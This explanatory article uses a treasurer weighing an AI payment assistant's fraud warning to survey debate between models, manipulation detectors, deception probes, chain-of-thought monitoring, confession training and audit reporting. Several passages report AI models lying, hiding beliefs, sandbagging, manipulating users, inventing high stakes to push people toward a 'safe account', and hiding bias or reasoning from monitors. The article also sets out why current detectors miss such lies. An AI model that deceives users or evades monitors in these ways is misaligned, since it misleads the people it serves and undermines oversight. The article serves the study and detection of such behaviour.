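
These studies all concern honest mistakes. A second model should be better at catching a lie that serves one operator, because another company has no reason to make its model repeat that lie. A second opinion is therefore more useful to the treasurer if she suspects the payment software of lying to earn a fee than if she suspects it of misunderstanding how suppliers change banks.

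### Two models that argue

The treasurer could also ask one model to argue that the payment is fraudulent and another to argue that it is genuine, then judge between them. AI safety researchers proposed this method, called debate, in 2018 to help people supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do. Each model can strengthen its case by mentioning what the other leaves out. The model arguing for fraud would point to the three-week-old account, and its opponent would point to the supplier's signed letter.

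In two recent experiments, debate helped human judges more than hearing one side did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after a single AI argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions on unfamiliar scientific topics, in three short turns each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single AI arguing for one answer produced no improvement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so even answering at random after the debate would have improved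 their accuracy on average. The percentages correspond to about 92 people, too few to distinguish 57.6 per cent reliably from 50.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Across these judges and others who later discussed their debate in groups, 61 per cent of answers given after the debate were correct, compared with 74 per cent among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. When the researchers combined individual judgements by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43 to 62.5 per cent. Discussing the debate afterwards did not measurably improve accuracy. The treasurer might therefore do better to ask each nearby colleague for a separate verdict than to hold a meeting.

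Debate does not always help. When the judges were language models that had not been told to hold a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, from 72 to 47.5 per cent. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues report that debate helps when the debaters can read a source that the judge can't see, but that otherwise it has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly. The treasurer's two models would know only what she had told them, so they could help her weigh the evidence but not find out who owns the account.

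### Who gains?

The last check is to ask who makes or loses money under each choice. It takes seconds and needs nobody's cooperation, but it mainly changes how likely the treasurer thinks deception is before she looks at other evidence. If the software company earns a fee for each stopped payment, for example, she should look harder for outside evidence.

Often someone gains whichever choice the person makes. A fraudster gains if she pays, and the software company gains if she doesn't. If the assistant learned in training to get payments stopped, its warning may be false even though perhaps nobody gains from it.

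Recognising an assistant's motive also doesn't always stop it from influencing people. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who noticed that an assistant was steering their shopping still often chose the product it promoted. Someone who notices a conflict of interest should therefore compare the alternatives in a source the assistant doesn't control, such as independent reviews.

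### Programs that do the checking

AI Watchdog is a separate program that watches a conversation and warns the user when the AI seems to be manipulating them. It appears on screen as a cartoon dog that barks. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 Americans who used an AI to plan a trip to Paris and prepare a work presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the AI followed instructions to manipulate the user, for example with flattery, false claims of personal experience or favouritism towards a brand.

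Without the program, people followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations. People who got live warnings they could dismiss followed 53.7 per cent. One recommendation was for a hotel that cost more than its rival and had a lower rating on Google. Half of the people without the program chose it, compared with 13 per cent of those who got these warnings.

Making people write a reply to each warning didn't clearly help. Compliance in that group was 63.0 per cent, not significantly different from either of the other groups. Two groups that learned about manipulation beforehand followed about 60 per cent of the recommendations, which was also not a significant improvement. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

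The warnings affected what people did more than whether they noticed manipulation. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80 per cent flagged none of the ten scripted messages. The dismissable warnings didn't measurably increase flagging or people's later awareness of manipulation.

Unlike DISARM's labels, which came from the AI's own plan, these warnings came from a language model that detected manipulation from the text. In the group with dismissable warnings, it flagged an average of 8.7 of the ten scripted messages and 4.1 of the other 18. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 4 (87 per cent divided by 23 per cent), the same as for the treasurer's colleague. The estimate is rough because the AI didn't always follow its script. The compliance figures also can't show whether the warnings put people off good advice.

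An inaccurate checker can make people's judgement worse. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), 545 people read transcripts of an old television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. The researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI was right 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, and told only some participants how accurate it was.

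| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Change in people's accuracy | Switched, accuracy shown | Change in people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | −5 points | 14% | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | −2 points | 17% | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | +10 points | 23% | +10 points |

Only the 5-point loss and the two 10-point gains were statistically significant. People who didn't know the AI's accuracy expected it to be right about 60 per cent of the time, so they followed the worst adviser almost as often as the best. The transcripts that fooled the worst adviser were also the hardest for people, who got only 28 per cent right on their own. A checker may therefore fail in the cases where its user most needs help. Before relying on one, the treasurer should find out how often it misses deception and how often it raises false alarms.

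### Having a check and using it

Many people don't use a check even when it is one click away. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were testing an AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got a more conversational version trusted it more, even when the claim was absurd.

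The researchers also varied what people could do about their doubts. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that checked the information, which was optional for one group and required for another. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button. McVerry (2026) writes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news report, that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Just under half of those who had a choice clicked it.

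People who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, which may explain part of the difference between them and those who didn't check. Because all the information was false, the experiment shows that checking can lower trust in a wrong answer, but not whether it also lowers trust in a right one.

Checking seems to be more of a habit than a response to a suspicious answer. Of the 199 people in the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether they checked, but people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a chatbot with a warm, friendly style. A company can avoid relying on its employees' suspicions by setting a rule, for example that someone must call the supplier whenever its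 bank details change.

### The treasurer's ten minutes

The treasurer should first call her bank, using the number printed on the company's bank card, not one from the assistant, an email or a web search. The supplier knows more about its own account, but the bank can hold the payment while she makes other checks.

She should ask the bank whether the payment is still waiting, when it will leave and whether the bank has flagged the payee. She can also use the departure time to check the assistant's deadline. If it is two o'clock and the bank won't release the money until five, the ten-minute deadline was false, although this alone won't tell her whether the assistant lied or made a mistake.

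If the bank puts her in a queue, her colleague can call the supplier on the number in the contract. While she waits, she can ask the assistant for a prediction that the bank can test, and she can put the question to two fresh sessions. She should make these checks with the assistant only if they don't delay either call.

If neither the bank nor the supplier answers, she may have only the opinions of AI models to go on. Suppose that a fresh session and a second model both agree with the warning, and that each is three times as likely to agree if the payment is fraudulent as if it is genuine. If their errors were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be 9, and her estimate of the chance of fraud would rise from 50 to 90 per cent. But if the models share most of their mistakes, the second one's agreement might multiply the odds by only 1.3, and her estimate would rise to about 80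 per cent. Both models would be relying on her description of the payment, without being able to check who owns the account.

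## What can researchers detect inside the model?

The treasurer can check what the assistant tells her, but she can't see how it produced the answer. Researchers with access to the model can partly see this by measuring its internal activity, reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, or training it to report its own misconduct. Most tests of these methods use lies that researchers ordered or trained models to tell, which may not resemble a lie the assistant would tell her.

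### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token gets a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that sorts answers into honest and dishonest using these numbers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives a common formula:

P(deceptive) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and b, and uses σ to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that dishonest examples score high and honest ones score low.

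In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential deception probe, trained on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, using the activations after layer 22. The probe scores each token in a new answer and averages the scores. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 1 per cent of answers to ordinary requests would exceed it.

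With that threshold, the probe reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of lies in a set of role-play scenarios. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the published code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute also built a probe that uses a follow-up question. They asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, and took the activations at the point where it answered yes or no. For training, they asked models which country a famous city is in, and instructed them to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The probe can therefore learn to recognize a lie even when the model denies it.

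### What does a 1 per cent false-alarm rate mean?

Honest answers may greatly outnumber lies, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, many of the flagged answers could be honest. The table shows the expected results if a company ran the corrected probe on 10,000 answers and it detected 73.2 per cent of lies.

| Share of answers that are lies | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Alarms that are correct |
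|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 366 of 500 | 95 | 79% |
| 1% | 73 of 100 | 99 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 100 | 7% |

If these rates applied to the treasurer's assistant, an alarm would raise her estimate of the chance of deception from 5 to 79 per cent, and no alarm would lower it to about 1.4 per cent. The rates may not apply, because the researchers set the threshold using ordinary requests. Honest fraud warnings might set off the alarm more often because they have to discuss deception.

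A detector can score well on AUROC, another common measure, and still miss most lies when few false alarms are allowed. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the dishonest runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when the threshold allowed them on 1 per cent.

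Those false-alarm rates are for single turns, and an agent may take many turns to finish a task. Suppose an honest run has 20 turns, false alarms occur independently, and one is enough to flag the run. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per turn, the probe would flag about 18 per cent of honest runs, which is nearly the same as the proportion of dishonest runs it caught.

### Lies that nobody ordered

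An assistant may lie without being told to if its operator has a business reason to deceive, and probes can be much worse at catching these lies than instructed ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on a small Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9 per cent of the small model's uninstructed lies and 2 per cent of the larger model's.

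Lies that a model learns in training are also difficult to detect. *Liars' Bench* (2025) collected lies that models told on instruction or after special training, and found that probes often did little better than chance at detecting them. However, some of the trained models may not have been lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may repeat it as a reflex.

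Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something that their written reasoning revealed. One model assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when it translated a user's sentence into French, but if a user asked about their gender, it said it had no information. The researchers also checked whether some of the models acted on their hidden beliefs in situations the training hadn't covered.

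Researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest. Guessing at random would score 0.5. The median for the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.85 on lies told on instruction to 0.52 on the trained models. The follow-up probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A third detector, based on patterns in the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

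The probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers instructed an ordinary model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the follow-up probe scored 0.85, so the special training probably caused that probe's decline. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored at chance even on the ordinary model, which suggests that it can't detect this kind of lie whether the model is trained or instructed to tell it.

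### What else could a probe be measuring?

A probe can score well by learning something that merely accompanies lies in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier probes on 8,916 answers. Half were correct answers that models gave as an ordinary assistant, and half were false ones that the same models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

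But a probe could do this by detecting the instruction to play a character. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same instruction, one version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and the follow-up probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so both did worse than guessing.

One reason may be that the probes don't distinguish honesty from obedience. In another test, the researchers asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answers as more truthful. If an operator orders an assistant to lie, the lie is obedient too, so a probe with this fault could rate it as more truthful and wrongly reassure the treasurer.

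The researchers then trained a new probe that included examples in which the model was told to answer falsely. It scored about 0.98 on the role-play answers, whether or not they shared an instruction, which is encouraging because its training data contained no role-play characters. But the researchers tested only short conversations and models of moderate size. On one newer model, the follow-up probe passed all three tests for such confusions and still scored only 0.17 on role-play answers with a shared instruction, so other confusions probably remain.

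Another approach is to break the activations into thousands of features and have an AI label each one. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested such labels in a game where a model could win by lying about which team it led. All 38 models lied at least once, though the researchers tested some only a few times. Most of the features labelled as deception stayed inactive during the lies. Adjusting more than 100 of them didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying, although the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas.

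DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with insider trading. Without relying on labels, they found patterns that separated answers in which a model made an illegal trade from those in which it refused. But some of the most distinctive features concerned securities regulation and the execution of trades, so the patterns may reflect trading rather than dishonesty. They describe their results as preliminary.

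The KnownLieBench researchers also looked for signs that a model still has the right answer available when it gives a false one. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, they used 16 short scenarios in which a customer asked whether she was eligible for something. They translated the activations of two models into a score for how strongly "yes" outweighed "no". The score was similar under honest and deceptive instructions when the customer asked her question, but it was lower under the deceptive instruction when the model began to answer.

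In one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the score also distinguished eligible customers from ineligible ones before the answer began, which suggests that information about eligibility was available to the model. The later drop is harder to interpret, because a model about to write "no" would probably show a lower score for "yes" whatever its reason. The researchers warn that the scores don't measure belief or intent. These scenarios were also separate from the benchmark's longer conversations.

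### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, often where the user can't see it. This reasoning can expose a lie directly. The model that assumed its user was a woman wrote in its chain of thought that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing it.

Cooney and colleagues gave such reasoning to a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which needed no special training. The judge also saw the conversation, but not the model's instructions, which might have included an order to lie. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 8 or more as an alarm.

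The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82, much higher than any probe's, partly because the researchers kept only conversations where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. On Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning in this way, the judge scored 0.53 even on lies the model was instructed to tell.

The treasurer can't work out how much an alarm should count from balanced accuracy alone. A score of 0.82 could mean that the judge catches 65 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest statements, or that it catches 82 per cent and wrongly flags 18 per cent. If she initially put the chance of a lie at 5 per cent, an alarm would raise her estimate to about 77 per cent in the first case and 19 per cent in the second.

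A model's explanation can leave out the real reason for its answer. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, showed models examples in which a star marked the correct answer. The models then chose starred answers that were wrong and defended them with arguments about the subject, without mentioning the star. The researchers suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its choice and so may not be hiding anything.

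If researchers use a model's written reasoning to decide which answers are lies, they will mislabel as honest any lie that the reasoning doesn't mention. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and colleagues warn that future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, or may write it in a code that a monitor can't read. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that written reasoning was becoming less reliable as evidence of what its models were doing.

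### Training a model to confess

In 2025, OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after their main answer. It rewarded honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task, so that admitting to misconduct wouldn't lower a model's reward for the task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that few cases of misconduct went unconfessed.

False confessions also make a confession weaker evidence. OpenAI's model falsely admitted to hallucinating in 11 per cent of cases. If it just as often admitted to lies it hadn't told, a confession would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 9 (100 divided by 11, assuming it confessed to every real lie). That would raise the treasurer's estimate of the probability of deception from 5 to about 32 per cent. Such a confession would be much stronger evidence than one she gets by accusing the assistant, but deception would still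 be less likely than not.

*Split Personality Training* proposes keeping the honest reporter in a set of added weights that are switched off while the model answers the user, so training the reporter can't change the model's ordinary behaviour. The paper also describes an earlier method in which models trained to admit factual mistakes became more likely to admit hidden aims too. This is some evidence that confession can extend beyond the cases in the training data.

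Hopkins and colleagues trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to answer whether they had lied, with about 5,000 examples in each training set. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Detectors trained on other lies almost always missed cases where a model had deliberately performed badly.

Larger models often did better without any training. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt. Models also judged conversations better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?", possibly because a model playing a character tends to stay in character.

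Some models confess to hidden habits that nobody trained them to have. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four such habits, including inventing academic citations, and it confessed on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent. Llama also answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden" objective, but no when asked about a "secret" one.

### How do researchers know which answers are lies?

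Researchers need known deceptive answers to measure a detection rate and known honest answers to measure a false-alarm rate. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

In one test, researchers tell a model that a correct answer to a biology question will help someone build a weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. The explanation suggests that the model wasn't trying to fool the user, though the letter alone would look like deception.

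Role-play creates a similar problem. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions from the MASK honesty test and asked who had probably written them, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a model treats such a test as fiction, a detector might be right not to flag its false statements as lies. But flagging them could still be useful, because a real user may believe them. Von Klinski and colleagues count role-played falsehoods as lies for that reason.

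Even when a model's output misleads another system, it can be hard to tell whether the model intended to deceive. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This could be a plan to hide its bias or a habit it acquired in training, and researchers can't tell which from the summaries alone.

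Mistakes in the labels can make a good detector look bad. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25 per cent of their labels after an AI judge reviewed them. In one part of *Liars' Bench*, an automated check by Cooney and colleagues contradicted the labels on 34 per cent of the answers marked as lies and 13 per cent of those marked as honest. If a third of the supposed lies were honest answers, a perfect detector would appear to catch only two-thirds of the lies.

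Test sets can also make detectors look too good. Researchers can include a lie only if they already have some way to show that the model believes something else, so their tests leave out lies that no known method can reveal. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection contest adds that the lies often concerned facts that a judge could check. Misleading judgements about how to weigh evidence may be much harder to catch.

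*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that methods using a model's internal activity are more promising than those using only its words. This is plausible, because a careful liar has more control over its words than over its internal activity. But the results on models trained to lie show that current probes often miss whatever useful information the activations contain.

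### What reaches the user

The treasurer probably can't run a probe on her assistant, which requires access to its activations. She is more likely to read a statement from the developer or an outside auditor that tests found no sign of deception. She can weigh this testimony as she weighed her colleague's accusation.

Suppose an audit finds a problem in 80 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly finds one in 1 per cent of honest models. If the auditor always publishes the result, 20 per cent of deceptive models and 99 per cent of honest ones get a clean report, a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. A clean report then lowers a person's estimate of the chance that the model is deceptive from 5 to about 1 per cent. If the developer instead controls publication and issues a clean summary half the time when the audit finds a problem, 60 per cent of deceptive models get a clean summary, and the estimate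 falls only to about 3 per cent.

Even an honest auditor could offer less reassurance with current probes. If the follow-up probe detected 31 per cent of trained lies with 1 per cent false alarms, consistent with its balanced accuracy of 0.65, a negative result would lower her estimate only to about 3.5 per cent. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful alongside other auditing tools, but can't yet support a confident claim about what a model believes. An auditor who used a probe to claim a 95 per cent chance that a model has no hidden goal would go well beyond this evidence.

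A report is more useful if it gives the detection and false-alarm rates, describes the lies used in the test, and identifies who ran the test and who could block publication. The treasurer should also check that the report covers the version of the AI she is using.

Even a thorough audit of the model may not cover the private instructions that a software company adds later. If the treasurer suspects the company that sells her payment software, a clean report from the model's developer should reassure her only if the auditors tested the model with that company's instructions.

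## When should a person act on a claim that cannot be checked in time?

If neither the bank nor the supplier answers the phone, the treasurer has to decide about the payment before she knows whether the warning is true. She can hold it without believing the assistant, just as she might take an umbrella when rain is unlikely. How sure she needs to be depends on how much harm would come from wrongly holding the payment and from wrongly sending it.

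### How sure is sure enough?

Call the probability that a claim is true p, the cost of acting on it if it is false L, and the cost of ignoring it if it is true M. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × L and ignoring the claim costs p × M. Acting is therefore cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as:

p > L / (L + M)

Suppose that holding a genuine payment until tomorrow would cost the company £2,000 in late fees and delayed deliveries, and that releasing a fraudulent one would cost £98,000. The threshold for holding the payment is:

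2,000 / (2,000 + 98,000) = 0.02, or 2 per cent

Holding a payment because of a warning can make sense even when the warning is probably false. Suppose two out of 100 warnings are true. Holding all 100 payments would waste £2,000 on each of the 98 genuine payments and save £98,000 on each of the two frauds, so the total waste and the total saving would both be £196,000. If three of the warnings were true, holding all the payments would save more than it wasted.

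Now suppose the assistant asks her to move the money to a "safe account" instead. If its claim is false, the account may well belong to a fraudster, and the company loses £98,000. Suppose also that if the claim is true and she leaves the money where it is, the bank can still protect it, but the disruption costs £2,000. The two costs are the reverse of those in the earlier case, so the threshold for acting on the claim is 98 per cent.

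Her colleague's accusation raised her estimate of the chance of deception from 5 to 17 per cent. If she puts the chance of an honest mistake at 10 per cent and assumes that a deceptive warning is always false, there is a 73 per cent chance that the warning is true. That is far more than she needs to hold the payment, but too little to move the money. The estimate is probably also too high for the request to move the money, because fraudsters often ask people to move money to a "safe" account.

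She may not need to settle whether the assistant is honest. An honest assistant can still be mistaken, so proof of its honesty would raise the chance that its claim was true only to 73 out of 83, or 88 per cent, which is still too low to justify using the safe account. Even with proof that the assistant had a hidden objective, she should still hold the payment if more than 2 per cent of its warnings were true.

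The rule compares average costs, so it works best for losses the company can absorb. If losing £98,000 would bankrupt the company, she should count that loss as more than £98,000, which would make her even more willing to hold the payment and even less willing to move the money.

### When is it worth paying for more time?

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient now, withhold treatment or order a test first. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and test only if it falls in between, where a test is worth its cost and risk.

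Suppose the treasurer's bank charges £200 to hold the payment for an hour, which gives her time to find out for certain whether it is fraudulent. The last column shows the average cost of each choice if the chance of fraud is 73 per cent.

| Choice | Cost if fraudulent | Cost if genuine | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the payment now | £98,000 | £0 | £71,540 |
| Hold it until tomorrow | £0 | £2,000 | £540 |
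| Pay for an hour and check | £200 | £200 | £200 |

Paying for the hour is the cheapest choice when the chance of fraud is between about 0.2 and 90 per cent. At 73 per cent, she should pay up to £540 for it, because holding the payment until tomorrow would cost £540 on average.

Real checks leave some doubt, which can make the hour much less valuable. In the earlier example, the supplier confirmed the new account in 98 per cent of genuine changes and 1 per cent of frauds. Starting from a 73 per cent chance of fraud, a confirmation gives:

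73/27 × 1/98 = 0.028, or a probability of about 2.7 per cent

This is still above 2 per cent, so she should hold the payment whatever the supplier tells her, and paying £200 for time to make only that call would be a waste. But suppose the bank can also tell her whether the name on the account matches the supplier's, and a match is a tenth as likely in a fraud as in a genuine change. If the checks are independent and both results favour the payment, the chance of fraud falls to about 0.3 per cent. She could then release the payment, so the hour would be worth buying.

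Not checking can also be the right choice. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call to check that it was working, but then they would miss a jungle trip. The researchers counted people who skipped the call as trusting the robot too much. By the reasoning above, though, skipping it is a mistake only if the risk to the cat outweighs the value of the trip.

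People with an AI adviser may be too reluctant to wait. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people in one experiment were about 16 percentage points less likely to decline to answer when AI advice was available, and their accuracy was about 18 points lower. Raising the stakes did not significantly change either effect.

When the treasurer has to act before she can check the claim, she should usually choose a step she can undo. She can hold a payment today and send it tomorrow, but she may never recover money she has sent to a fraudster. If she judged the assistant's honesty in ten minutes, she would be relying on weak evidence, and holding the payment lets her wait for better evidence.

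However, cautious steps can cause losses or delays. If the payment is a deposit on a building and the contract lapses at noon, holding the payment might cost far more than £2,000. In the Georgia Tech driving simulation, people who obeyed the robot's false police warning took longer to get their friend to hospital.

### What if the AI invents the stakes?

A manipulator who knows the rule can exploit it by exaggerating the cost of ignoring a claim. If the assistant tells the treasurer that the fraud will empty every company account and cost £1,998,000, the threshold for holding the payment falls from 2 to 0.1 per cent. The assistant can also understate the cost of acting, for instance by telling her that she can reverse a transfer to the safe account at any time.

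Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom told as a story in 2009. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues the story. A stranger in a dark alley has claimed magical powers and offered Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal hands it over, because even a tiny chance of such a reward seems worth more than what is in the wallet.

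*Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan's preprint about protecting AI agents from such offers, sets out the arithmetic behind them. Suppose the stranger promises a reward R, the victim thinks there is a probability p of receiving it, and the requested act would cause a loss of D. The act seems worthwhile whenever p × R is greater than D. The stranger can always name a reward large enough to satisfy this condition, and never has to deliver it.

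One reply is that the more people someone claims to have the power to affect, the less believable the claim should be. The Effective Altruism Forum's article on *Pascal's mugging* describes a prior under which the chance that someone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the probability shrinks in proportion.

Suppose an unknown AI agent warns the treasurer of a £98,000 loss, and she gives the warning a 1 per cent chance of being true. Ignoring it costs £980 on average and holding the payment costs £1,980, so she releases the payment. The agent then raises the supposed loss to £980,000. If she still gives the warning a 1 per cent chance, ignoring it costs £9,800 on average, and she should hold the payment. If she lowers her estimate to 0.1 per cent, the average cost stays at £980, and she should still release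 it.

It is hard to know how fast the probability should fall. Large frauds do happen, and someone who discounted every large claim could ignore a true warning. The treasurer can often avoid the problem by working out the stakes herself. She knows the size of the payment, so she doesn't need the assistant's estimate of what the company would lose by sending it.

Razdan prefers a cutoff, under which the agent ignores any outcome less probable than a complete failure of its own reasoning or perception, which might include malicious deception. This would protect Pascal from the stranger but would do little for the treasurer, because a 1 per cent chance of losing £1 million is too probable to ignore and a manipulator could invent a claim of about that size.

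Rules fixed in advance offer her more protection, because a manipulator can't lower a threshold that nobody recalculates during the conversation. For example, her company could forbid staff to send money to an account that an AI provided, however urgent the reason. It could also require them to hold any flagged payment for up to an hour while a second person calls the supplier. In Russell's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates, and they discuss how much this would help him plan to avoid future muggings.

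People under stress may also follow fixed rules more reliably than they make fresh judgements. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, although their overall performance, communication and recall of the case got worse.

A fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, and a manipulator who knows the rule can try to exploit it. If the rule is to hold a payment after a warning, someone can delay a supplier's money just by triggering a false one. That is a good reason to limit how long staff can hold a payment without outside evidence.

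### Following bad advice in an emergency

A person under pressure may act without weighing the consequences at all. The roboticist Paul Robinette and his colleagues tested this with a mock building fire in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and half of them saw it perform poorly on the way. Artificial smoke then set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit, and all 26 participants followed its direction.

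Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) adds that the robot had led some people into the wrong room and circled there twice. During the fire, it pointed to a back exit instead of the marked doorway they had entered through. In smaller follow-up tests, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered.

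Some of this trust was reasonable, because smoke filled the hallway they had come through and a robot built for emergencies might know a safer route. Following it towards a dark room blocked by furniture is much harder to defend. The researchers suggest that time pressure made the robot seem like an authority. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes, but those experiments also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that time pressure was the cause.

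Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied grave decisions without a time limit. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies, and then had to recall which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after warning them that it could be wrong. The researchers had also reminded participants that a mistake could kill children. Participants then made a final judgement and decided whether to fire a simulated missile.

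In the first experiment, which had 135 participants, people reversed their judgement 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent on their first answers to 53.8 per cent after the disagreement. In the second experiment, which had 423 participants, people reversed their judgement 67.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

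On average, participants were about 55 per cent confident in their first answers. Switching would often have made sense if the robot had been right 70 per cent of the time, so their main mistake was overestimating the robot. They never learned which answers were correct, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. But they seemed to consider the consequences of being wrong. They were less willing to change a judgement from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, which fits the threshold rule if killing a civilian is the worse mistake.

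People may rely less on AI for moral questions. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military decisions, reports that no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and that many doubted its moral judgement. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a change in decisions, because people may not notice how much an adviser has influenced them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied AI advice in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples, by comparing the same 28 participants with and without time pressure. Their average score for reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a modest but statistically significant increase. *From 911 to Hospital* cites earlier studies in which people relied on AI more when they had little time to look at a problem first, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards.

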